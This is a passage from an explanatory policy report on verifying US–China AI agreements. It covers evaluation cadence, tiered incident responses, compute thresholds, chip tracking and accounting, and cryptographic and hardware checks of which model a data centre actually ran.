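|---|---|---|
| Continuous testing | 6 months | about 14 hours |
| 3 months | 9 months | about 8 hours |
| 12 months | 18 months | under 2 hours |

If governments tested models only once a year, they would have to set a low threshold for safeguards, which would cover many models that were below the danger level. More frequent testing would let them set a higher threshold and restrict fewer models. But progress comes in steps, as companies release new models, and a single release could jump from below the threshold to above the danger level. Testers also need long enough tasks, and METR's current suite cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

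### Shorter and more frequent assessments

Bengio's team and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which produce major international assessments, have already concluded that one report a year is too slow. In his foreword to the October 2025 update, Bengio wrote that significant changes can occur within months, sometimes weeks, so his team would publish short updates between full editions. The Panel also plans to follow its *Preliminary Report* with briefs on fast-moving issues, and its next annual report is timed for a UN meeting in May 2027.

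A short update reduces T in the formula. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out in February 2026, about two months after its cut-off for evidence. A reader who relied on it until a new edition appeared a year later would be using evidence 14 months old. On the trends above, task length would have grown between 4-fold and 11-fold in that time. Updates every three months, with the same two-month delay, would keep the evidence less than about five months old and the growth to at most 2.4-fold.

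But some evidence takes a long time to gather, however often reports are published. To test whether a model helps novices with laboratory work, researchers have to recruit people and wait for them to finish. By the time the researchers publish, the company may have replaced the model. Faster reports also leave less time for review. Outside experts, nominees from more than 30 countries, companies and civil society groups all commented on drafts of the 2026 report, and that review is part of the reason governments that distrust one another might accept it.

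The Panel calls the evidence dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", citing three responses: tests that keep changing, research into models' inner workings, and monitoring of models after release. It acknowledges obstacles to each, including the cost of new tests, outsiders' limited access to closed models, and the lack of a common standard for analysing how people use AI without exposing their private data. Its optimism is reasonable if governments and companies pay for this work and open their models to it, but the Panel cannot require them to do so.

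### Response levels instead of one red line

Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state think tank in Beijing, has proposed several levels of response instead of one fixed red line. A single line is hard to place when capabilities change quickly. If states set it low, ordinary models will soon cross it and states may stop taking it seriously. If they set it high, they may have no agreed response to anything less than a catastrophe. With several levels, they could start with a warning or a request for information and keep their strongest measures for the most serious cases.

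States would still have to agree on what separates the levels. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* discussed the similar problem of which incidents Washington and Beijing should report to each other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson argued that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

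Those examples could serve as three levels, with technical staff handling the first, ministers the second and heads of government the third. Levels defined this way would last much longer than a benchmark, because a hospital closure will be as serious in 2030 as in 2026. But states could apply them only after an incident had happened. To act earlier, states would also need levels based on what models can do, and would have to keep replacing the tests used to set them.

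More levels also mean more boundaries to argue over. If a company caused an incident, its government would have an incentive to rate the incident one level too low, and the other government might lack the records to show otherwise. Triolo pointed out that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such rules, a government might not know that an incident had happened, let alone which level it belonged to.

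## Checking computing power because safety cannot be checked

Red lines and response levels work only if both governments can apply them to the same case and get the same answer. A treaty banning unsafe models would fail that test, because two honest inspectors could study the same model and disagree about whether it was safe. Detailed proposals for AI agreements therefore tend to limit something easier to measure, usually the amount of computation used to train a model.

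### From a goal to a checkable claim

In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury Secretary, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Almost anyone could support that goal, but an inspector would struggle to check whether a country was meeting it. For example, it isn't clear whether an officer who approves 200 computer-proposed targets in ten minutes counts as human involvement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the two governments still have to decide which operations are major and how much human participation is enough. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

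A promise about model safety has the same problem. The table shows how the promise addresses the danger less directly as negotiators narrow it to something that can be checked.

| Promise | What an inspector would need | What the promise leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Our models are safe" | An agreed meaning of "safe" and a way to prove it | Nothing, if anyone could check it |
| "Our models cannot help a novice make a pathogen" | Proof that an ability is absent | Every other danger |
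| "Our models score below 30% on this virology test" | The right model, a secret test and a model that tries | Whether the score reflects real ability |
| "We have trained no model with more than 10²⁶ operations" | Records of the chips and what they did | Whether the models are dangerous |

Scher and Thiergart suggest that an ideal agreement might allow dangerous development only after international approval of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They set that idea aside because AI safety is too poorly understood to say much about how approval would work. Instead, they use a limit on the size of the main training run as a proxy, though they claim only that this size is sometimes a proxy for risk.

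Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach to a more ambitious goal. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to prevent the premature development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Nobody has a way to detect superintelligence before it exists, so their draft agreement limits the scale of training and verifies those limits by tracking chips.

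On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by 12 American, Chinese and European researchers on how governments could turn goals into claims of this kind. It discusses three complementary approaches, called oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. The mechanisms vary in maturity, and the paper doesn't present any of the approaches as ready to use. It calls for more research, testing and discussion with public authorities and industry to find arrangements that both countries would accept. The mix of nationalities could help in finding them, since each country has reason to distrust a method that only the other's experts designed.

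A limit on the computing power used to train a model is attractive because 10²⁶ operations means the same thing in China and the United States, and counting the operations doesn't require understanding the model. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI Models* (2025), a short science brief, lists computing power among the possible ways to verify AI models, along with audits by people and safeguards in software and hardware.

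### How much calculation training takes

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication. For language models, a common rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

For each token, the model performs one multiplication and one addition per weight, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more. A model with 1 trillion weights, trained on 17 trillion tokens, therefore takes about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or roughly 10²⁶ FLOP. (Some models use only a fraction of their weights on each token, and then only that fraction counts.)

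Governments have already written compute thresholds into rules. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A 2023 US executive order temporarily required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*). Developers can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, so a compute limit, unlike a test of the finished model, can apply before a dangerous model exists.

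Inspectors can also use the compute limit to estimate what size of facility to look for. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, which is roughly what a developer might get from an H100, a widely used AI chip made by the American company Nvidia. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so one chip performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in that time. Dividing the total number of operations in the run by that figure gives the number of chips needed to finish it in ninety days.

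| Training run | Chips needed to finish in 90 days | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 32 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 3 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 | 0.3 megawatts |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10,000 H100s with about 10 megawatts, and the power figures here use that ratio. It reports that satellites can reliably find data centres above that size but may miss smaller ones. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP at a single site would need a data centre about three times the 10-megawatt threshold. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need 40 servers with eight chips each, which would fit in one large room.

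Those detection figures assume that nobody is hiding the building. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which would be enough for even the largest run in the table. The developer also chooses the deadline, so a state willing to wait about 290 days instead of 90 could do the 10²⁶ run with 10,000 chips.

### Watching from outside

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect a forbidden training run or data centre, grouped by whose cooperation each needs. A state can use the first five without the suspected state's permission.

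| Method | What it might reveal | How a state might evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | Cooling equipment, construction, heat | Build underground, or pump the heat into a large body of water |
| Energy monitoring | Power use typical of many AI chips | Put the data centre inside a power plant |
| Customs data | Unexplained imports of chips | Make chips at home, or use older ones |
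| Financial intelligence | Large purchases of AI hardware | Buy through shell companies |
| Whistleblowers | Secret sites and what they are for | Keep the team small and closely guarded |

Energy monitoring could help detect hidden computing because every operation uses some electricity. State A might obtain data on State B's power grid through espionage, or measure activity on the grid itself. Wasil and colleagues warn that such coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. Kimpson and colleagues found that even with a trustworthy power meter, power measurements alone only weakly limit how much compute a deceptive operator can hide.

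Whistleblowers can report things that satellites can't photograph, such as the purpose of a training run. Wasil and colleagues cite an American programme that rewards people who report violations of securities law. In one case, it awarded $83 million after three insiders revealed that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. Money may not be enough if a state physically or digitally prevents its employees from contacting a verifier. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular in-person interviews, so that employees with something to report don't have to make contact first. Scher and Thiergart also expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for verifying a wide range of claims.

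None of these methods is reliable alone, so Wasil and colleagues propose combining them in what safety engineers call a Swiss cheese model, in which each method covers gaps in the others. If five methods each had a 30% chance of exposing a hidden site, and they failed independently, the site would escape all five about 17% of the time. But they probably would not fail independently. A small site gives off less heat, employs fewer people, costs less and needs fewer imported chips, so keeping a site small weakens all five methods at once.

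### Counting chips from the factory onwards

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips instead of relying on finding secret data centres, because very few companies can make advanced chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print their circuits, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Inspectors who watched these few factories could record each new chip and follow it to a declared data centre.

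Inspectors at the data centre would count the chips, compare their identifiers with the declared list and install cameras to check that no chips were removed. Arms control offers precedents for much of this. New START allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections a year, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, puts uniquely numbered seals on nuclear material to show whether anyone has moved it. The body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons can send inspectors at short notice if a member suspects a violation, and an AI agreement could allow the same.

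A chip could also report its own location by exchanging signals with servers in known places, which would time its replies. If a reply arrives after 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away, because the signal cannot travel faster than light. The chip signs each reply with a secret digital key. If State B extracted that key, it could move the chip and have another machine answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem with the method, and current chips probably need better protection against it. Inspectors could count chips by hand without this technology, but State B would have to let them in.

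Tracking new chips does not account for those that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI figures that put the world total at about 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch identified sites holding 15% of them, though it searched only public sources for large sites. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million or so belong to smaller known companies or unknown owners. Hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner. Even 300,000 could support nine simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

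Most states would presumably declare most of their chips when they joined an agreement. But a state that held some back would have a reason for doing so, which makes undeclared chips more worrying than their share of the total suggests.

### Accounting for what the chips did

Finding a data centre isn't enough to verify compliance, because companies use the same chips for permitted and forbidden work. Scher and Thiergart propose compute accounting, in which the operator records what its chips did and shows that the remaining time is too short for a violation.

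Suppose State B declares a site with 50,000 chips, and an agreement forbids training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Over 90 days, the site has 4.5 million chip-days (one chip working for one day). A forbidden run would take about 2.9 million, so State B must show that at least 1.6 million chip-days, a little over a third, went to something else. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, a forbidden run would take only 29,000 chip-days, and State B would have to account for more than 99% of its chips' time.

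The evidence could come from inspectors who repeat some of the declared work on trusted computers, or from devices attached to the chips. Stronger evidence requires State B to reveal more about its industry. Scher and Thiergart think that inspections can often substitute for technology that nobody has built yet, so a government in a hurry could choose more intrusive inspections over years of engineering. Whether State B would accept them is a political question, and Scher and Thiergart assume substantial political will from the start.

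### The optimistic finding and its assumptions

The most hopeful broad assessment is *Verification for International AI Governance*, published by Harack, Trager and colleagues in July 2025. They conclude that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology. To make that finding robust, they assume that developers can spread training across many sites with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may rapidly increase what a given amount of compute can do. They also assume that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for sensitive work, which a future treaty may have to cover without exposing secrets.

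The finding depends heavily on the type of agreement.

| Example of an agreement | Could states verify it today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
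| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate weapons that use AI | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

The agreements that states could verify today mostly involve sharing. They resemble earlier agreements on technologies such as civilian nuclear energy, which states already know how to manage. Harack and colleagues expect that states could verify a cap on training, in the fifth row, after a few years of intense work, and only if governments develop new equipment and install it in data centres. They can fairly be quoted as saying that verification is feasible, but it would be misleading to suggest that a government could sign a compute limit next month and check it.

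They do give a good reason for concentrating on chips. Training a model takes data, algorithms and compute, and only compute is a physical asset that an inspector can find, count and lock up. They expect this to stay true even if the methods of building AI change. But this argument is about what is easiest to control, and a state could control compute very well while the danger depended more and more on data and algorithms.

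### Better algorithms shrink the target

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Estimates of the yearly reduction range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold, partly because some include gains from better data and lessons from stronger models, while others cover only new training methods. Even at the low end, a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take only about 10²⁴ two years later.

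The next table starts from a capability that today takes 10²⁶ FLOP, or 32,000 chips for 90 days. The last column shows how long until the same capability needs fewer than 10,000 chips, below which satellite detection becomes unreliable.

| Yearly improvement | Chips needed after 1 year | Chips needed after 2 years | Time until satellites may miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 11,000 | 3,600 | 13 months |
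| 10 times | 3,200 | 320 | 6 months |
| 60 times | 540 | 9 | 3 to 4 months |

Improvement at 60 times a year may well not last for two years. But the table does not account for faster chips, which would lower all these numbers further.

Lowering the limit every year keeps the rule tied to the danger, but each reduction brings more companies, universities and countries under inspection, which raises the cost of enforcement. It also makes hidden sites harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten examine three tasks that any such agreement has to manage: monitoring known chips, controlling new ones and finding hidden ones. They conclude that finding hidden chips fails first as the limit falls.

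They are much more confident about the other two tasks. Inspectors track each chip individually, so it makes little difference whether a violation takes 300 chips or 30,000. If they can track every new chip, hidden stocks are a problem only at the start, because no one can add to them later. In the worst case, inspectors could cut the power to a monitored site or, because so few factories make the chips, halt production of new ones.

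This defence is sound but limited. The accounting example shows that a lower limit requires much more exact knowledge of what each site did, and shutting down a rival's data centres whenever that knowledge is insufficient is a severe remedy. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility and do not consider such problems. They also leave out the graphics chips in gaming computers. Harack and colleagues warn that the most powerful of these are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, and people buy them in ordinary shops.

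Defenders of compute limits can also point out that efficiency gains help the largest developers as well. If a new method cuts the computing power needed for training by two-thirds, a company with 100,000 chips can use it to build a more capable system than any before it. New dangers would still tend to appear first at the sites with the most chips and spread to smaller ones later. On this view, a compute limit can't keep a capability rare for ever, but it can delay its spread and help governments decide where to look first. The delay is more useful if governments spend it preparing defences.

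### Training in stages and running for longer

A limit on single training runs gives developers a reason to split them up. Four successive runs of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the same model add up to 1.2 × 10²⁶, although each is well below a limit of 10²⁶. Negotiators could close this gap by counting all the compute ever used to train a model. Inspectors would then have to know the history of its weights, which becomes difficult if a developer starts from someone else's open model. The developer might use 320 chips to add only 10²⁴ FLOP of training to a model that another company used a hundred times as much compute to create.

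Limits on training compute also don't account for what a model can do with more inference, which means running the model after it is trained. Producing one token takes about two operations per weight, so a model with a trillion weights uses about 2 × 10¹² FLOP per token. An attempt at a task that uses 50 million tokens therefore takes about 10²⁰ FLOP, a millionth of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. In AISI's cyber tests, token budgets of that size let the best models complete much longer tasks than smaller budgets did.

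A state that wanted thousands of copies of a model to work at once would still need many chips, which inspectors could count. In that sense, compute is a better guide to how much AI work a country can do than to how dangerous any one model is. This may become important if AI systems take over AI research, which could consist of many small experiments and much inference, with no single run large enough to exceed a limit on training compute. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

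Scher and Thiergart accept that agreements may eventually have to cover inference and post-training too. They consider inference hard to monitor because a verifier has to know about every copy of a model. One promising approach is to keep the weights inside a well-secured data centre and monitor it closely. This can't work for models whose weights are already public.

### Learning from stronger models

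A developer can also use less compute by learning from a rival that is ahead. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, yet China's best models perform about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. The ratio is nearer five to one in the UN panel's figures for the largest AI supercomputers. With either ratio, the gap in compute is a poor guide to how many months separate the two countries' models.

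ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* partly attributes the small gap between American and Chinese AI to "drafting", a cycling term for riding close behind another rider to save effort. A company that follows a few months behind can distil a stronger model, copy proven methods, buy the same specialised training data more cheaply, or benefit from stolen secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting. The second figure deserves less confidence because nobody can observe it directly.

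A verifier who looks only at a model's own training compute may underestimate what went into it. If State B trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP on answers from an American model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the register of State B's chips will show only the smaller number. Even an accurate register could therefore mislead State A about what the model can do.

An agreement that applied to the leaders would partly correct this. If no one may train a more capable model, followers will have nothing better to copy and will lose some of their advantage too. ChinaTalk makes a related argument about a slowdown by the United States alone. If drafting gains Chinese companies about six months, and American companies held their new models back for an extra six months, the Chinese companies would have about six months' less material to learn from. They could still copy from the models already available.

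### Many small sites

The chip counts so far assume that a training run takes place in one building. Scher and Thiergart worry that several sites with, say, 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. Seven such sites would have 35,000 chips, enough for 10²⁶ FLOP in about 83 days if communication caused no delays. Each site would draw about 5 megawatts, half the minimum that satellites can reliably detect. Although companies training openly have good reasons to use a few large data centres, a state hiding a forbidden run would have good reasons to avoid them.

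One proposed answer is to limit the connections between chips. Sites that train a model together must exchange enormous updates to its weights, while a chatbot's answers are only text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to the outside. If that outside connection carried 1 megabyte per second, the group could still send out about 250,000 four-byte tokens per second. Sending one set of updates for a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would take 23 days, and a large training run needs many thousands of such exchanges.

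Developers can compress the updates or exchange them less often, and Scher and Thiergart name progress in distributed training as a core difficulty of verification. Still, the idea needs only small changes to existing technology and no access to the model's code. Inspectors would need to visit the site to check that nobody had added another cable.

Dispersed training also strengthens the case for counting chips instead of buildings, since a training run spread across seven sites needs about as many chips as the same run at one site. Counting chips doesn't help with undeclared ones.

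Most of these remedies take years to build, and in the meantime the number of chips needed for a given capability falls. If states took five years to develop the system that Harack and colleagues describe, and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a capability that now takes 32,000 chips would by then take about 130. States could start tracking new chips much sooner, and each year of delay adds to the stock of untracked chips that inspectors would later have to find. IFP recommends that the United States use its new dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, which the two governments could do before they agree on any limit.

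## Proving what a computer ran without revealing the model

An inspector who has counted every chip in a data centre still doesn't know what the chips are calculating. Harack and colleagues point out in their study for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative that even a person in the same room as a computer can learn almost nothing about what it is computing without special tools. State B could show what its chips ran by handing over its weights, training data and code, but State A would then have a copy of a model that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. State B therefore has to show that a computation followed the rules while keeping nearly everything about it secret.

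One claim a state might need to prove is that the model in use is the one that passed the agreed tests. If nobody could check, State B could submit a weak model for testing and then run a stronger one. Ordinary customers have the same worry. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions an evaluation of companies that ran the Chinese model Kimi K2 for customers. Some of their versions were only 61–72% similar to a reference version, on a rough measure of how the model used tools. Because businesses would also pay for a way to check this claim, it is a sensible one to start with. More than 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026 to discuss such methods. The organisers' summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), describes proving which version of a model is running as technically manageable and commercially useful.

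### Five steps and what each side sees

The procedure starts when State B sends State A a hash of its model's weights. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, typically 64 characters long. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash or to work back from the hash to the file. The hash therefore commits State B to one exact model without revealing it. Hashing takes little computation, and software companies already use it to check that files have not changed.

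The steps below mostly follow *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. Cankaya offers the design as a working draft for others to criticise.

| Step | What happens | What State A sees | What State B sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | State B hashes the weights and the software that runs them | The hash | Everything |
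| Test | A protected computer checks the weights against the hash and runs State A's tests | Pass or fail | Pass or fail, but not the secret questions |
| Record | Devices on the data centre's cables hash all traffic in and out | A stream of hashes | The traffic and every hash that leaves |
| Challenge | Weeks later, State A picks some hashes at random | Its own choices | State A's choices |
| Recompute | Protected computers rerun the chosen work on the committed model | Pass, or the hashes of the records that failed | The same result |

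Suppose a user asks the model to summarise a contract. A network tap, a device that copies the signals on a cable, hashes the request and the summary along with all the other traffic. State B stores the original traffic and keeps an index of what each part contains. If State A later picks the hash that covers the contract, State B must supply the original data, since altering one character would change the hash. The protected computers then run the committed model on the contract and check that it produces the same summary. If State B had used a different model, the summaries would almost certainly differ.

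State B has to commit to its records before it knows which ones State A will choose to check, so it cannot falsify only those. State A can also recheck old hashes with better software, so any deception has to withstand future checks as well as present ones.

The protected computers are the hardest part, because they handle State B's weights and State A's verdict at the same time. Cankaya would put three separate groups of them inside State B's facility, one built by each state and one by a third party. They would connect to the outside only through monitored links, and a result would leave only if all three groups agreed. Simple glass splitters would send both states an identical copy of every outgoing signal, so State B could confirm that State A's computers were not sending out weights. But State A's computers could still send one bit of information by deliberately giving a wrong answer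 and blocking the result. The states would have to agree on how many such faults to tolerate before investigating.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) applies a similar principle to the taps, so that neither state has to trust a processor made by the other. Taps only capture what travels through the cables, but a cheater might smuggle data out by radio or along a power line. Cankaya thinks engineers are more likely to keep such leaks below about a kilobit per second than to stop them altogether. At that rate, sending out a trillion weights of two bytes each would take about 500 years, but a secretly running chatbot could send out its answers at dozens of words a second.

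### How many records to check

The arithmetic is the same as for test runs without a failure. If a share p of the records breaks the rules and State A checks n of them at random, the probability of finding at least one violation is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 300, this is about 95%.

| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% break the rules | Chance of detection if 0.1% do |
|---|---|---|
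| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 95% |

Three hundred checks work as well on a billion records as on a million, because the formula doesn't depend on the size of the data centre. The number of random checks therefore doesn't have to increase as AI companies grow. The formula assumes that a check always recognises a violation when it encounters one. If checks miss half of the violations they encounter, State A needs about 600 checks for the same 95% chance of detection.

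Sampling works well for detecting violations that take a lot of computing, such as a forbidden training run disguised as customer service, but it is nearly useless for detecting rare ones. If one request in a million produces instructions for making a pathogen, 300 checks have a 0.03% chance of finding such a request, and State A would need about 3 million checks for a 95% chance.

A state that wants to cheat without leaving the agreement also has to escape detection every time. Cankaya therefore argues that inspectors can deter such a state without making every violation impossible, as long as the likely loss from discovery exceeds the gain. But honest records can also fail a check because of a technical fault. If one in 10,000 did, and State A made 1,000 checks a day, it would get a false alarm about every ten days. State A could not treat every alarm as a treaty violation, and State B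 could pass off a real violation as a fault. Cankaya therefore wants the two states to measure the usual rate of faults beforehand and agree on how they would investigate a mismatch.

### Why an honest rerun can give a different answer

Recomputation is complicated because the same model often gives different answers to the same input. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. It calculates 1,000 + 4 as 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

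AI chips divide long sums among many small circuits. The order of addition depends on the type of chip, the software and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip processes together. Because of rounding, a different order can give a slightly different total. When two possible next words have almost equal scores, this difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then diverge. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model given the same input 1,000 times produced 80 different outputs, even though it always picked the highest-scoring word. A dishonest operator could therefore blame rounding for a mismatch that had another cause.

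Karvonen and colleagues allow small differences between the original run and a rerun, and measure them. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the operator and the checker use the same random seed. More than 98% of the tokens then match. For the rest, the checker calculates how far the operator's token fell short of the one the rerun would have chosen. A small gap is consistent with rounding, but a series of large gaps suggests a different model. In the researchers' tests, 300 tokens were enough to distinguish a model almost perfectly from a copy that stored each weight in 4 bits. The check also takes less computing time than the original work, because the checker can process the finished text all at once, often at three to five times the speed.

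Their method had more trouble with subtle changes. For one model, it was hard to distinguish slightly more random word choices from the normal variation between two types of chip. Any tolerance for such variation could also let a cheater hide a message in the choice between nearly tied words.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that the tolerance is mostly unnecessary. The results were identical to the last bit when he kept the chip type, software, weights, batch size and division of work among chips the same. The only real randomness he found came from a few programs in which the order of addition depended on which circuit finished first. Of the things an operator has to report, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the operator needs to record only one extra whole number for each pass through the model.

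The checker can use different chips from the operator's. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips, and used it to reproduce a full pass through a model with 4 billion weights. If this works for larger models, the checker could use rounding as evidence of what the operator ran. For example, an operator who secretly added a fifth request to a declared batch of four would often, though not always, change the last digits of the other answers. The program is a slow prototype and covers only Nvidia's chips, so a US–China agreement would also need a similar program for Chinese chips.

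Developers could instead make a model's results exactly repeatable. Other researchers have written software that adds numbers in a fixed order whatever the batch size. An early version reduced the chips' output by about 20%, though DeepSeek claims that its own version reduces it only minimally. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) replaces the rounded numbers with whole numbers, which give the same sum in any order. It reports identical results on different hardware for several real models. But State B would have to change how it runs its models, whereas Cankaya's method would only require it to keep better records.

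### Attestation and confidential computing

A chip can also produce evidence itself through attestation, a signed statement about which software it is running. The manufacturer builds a secret digital key into the chip. When the chip starts, it loads only approved system software, then hashes the program and the model and signs the hashes with its key. State A checks the signature and compares the model's hash with the one State B committed to.

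Confidential computing combines attestation with encryption, so that even the owner of the data centre cannot read what the chip is processing. State B could supply its encrypted weights, and State A its encrypted secret questions, to a program that both states had examined in advance. The program would release only the score. Nvidia's recent AI chips have the necessary features, and the UK AI Security Institute has used the technology in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers confidential computing usable today, at a limited scale, for calculations that are not very sensitive.

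Running a rival state's best model is about as sensitive as computing gets. State A must trust the company that made the chip and manages its keys, and Beijing has little reason to trust Nvidia with that, or Washington to trust Huawei. These security features also have a poor record. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component in 2020 despite its high security certification, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's products of this kind. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after they have sold the chips, so fixing one could mean replacing them. Replacing 4 million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

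The *AViD Workshop 2026* summary adds that current versions offer limited protection against anyone who can physically attack the chip, such as the data centre's owner. They are also typically unsuitable for running the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. For now, attestation would be useful evidence between a company and its own regulator, but weak evidence between rivals.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

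A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours without saying which is red. Your friend hides the balls, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. You say whether they were swapped. If the balls were identical, you would have to guess, with about one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, your friend is convinced but still doesn't know which ball is red.

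State B could use the mathematical equivalent to prove that "the weights with this hash turn this input into this output". State A would not need to trust any computer that handles the weights, which would remove the hardest part of the five-step procedure. Dong, the Tsinghua scholar, has written that modern cryptography can already prove such claims to an outsider without revealing a model's weights or data. That is true in principle and for fairly small models.

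Zero-knowledge proofs take a long time to compute. A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion weights. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from such a model would take about 18 days. That estimate counts a separate pass for each token, as if the model were still generating the text. A checker who already has the finished text could cover it in one pass, so 300 random checks would take one chip about 2.8 days. Zero-knowledge proofs are therefore much too slow to accompany every answer, but they may already be fast enough for spot checks on models of that size.

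Frontier models can be many times larger. Most of these systems also reveal the model's design, such as its number of layers, though they hide the weights. They calculate with whole numbers, so the result they prove can differ slightly from the chip's output unless they imitate its rounding, which takes more computation. A speaker at the May workshop argued that research over the previous two years had made real-time proofs for frontier models increasingly plausible in the coming years. Cankaya treats such proofs as a possible replacement for the protected computers if they improve enough.

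### Six layers of evidence

Mauricio Baker and four colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, wrote *Verifying International Agreements on AI* after 18 interviews with experts. They say State A must check two things: that the computing State B declares is accurately described and follows the rules, and that State B has no large undeclared uses of computing, in either known or hidden data centres. They propose six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle be enough for verification on its own.

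| Layer | How it would expose a violation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips sign a record of what they run | States may not trust the makers, and flaws are hard to repair |
| Network taps | Traffic between chips does not fit the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | The chips use more power than the declared work needs | The methods of analysis are unfinished |
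| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report it | Only a few loyal people may know |
| Interviews with staff | Their accounts conflict | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agents or intercepted messages reveal it | Other states can't easily check the evidence |

The layers cover one another's gaps, as in the Swiss cheese model. A flaw in a chip's security does not affect a power meter or an employee's willingness to report cheating. But a cheater needs only one gap that all the layers share. If every layer is good at checking declared work and none can find a hidden data centre, the agreement is only as reliable as the search for hidden data centres.

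Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical difficulty they identified, but those answers still have to be turned into working devices. They expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They published the study as a working paper, before formal peer review. The three layers that depend on people could start soonest because they need no new technology.

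### What the 2026 pilots have tested

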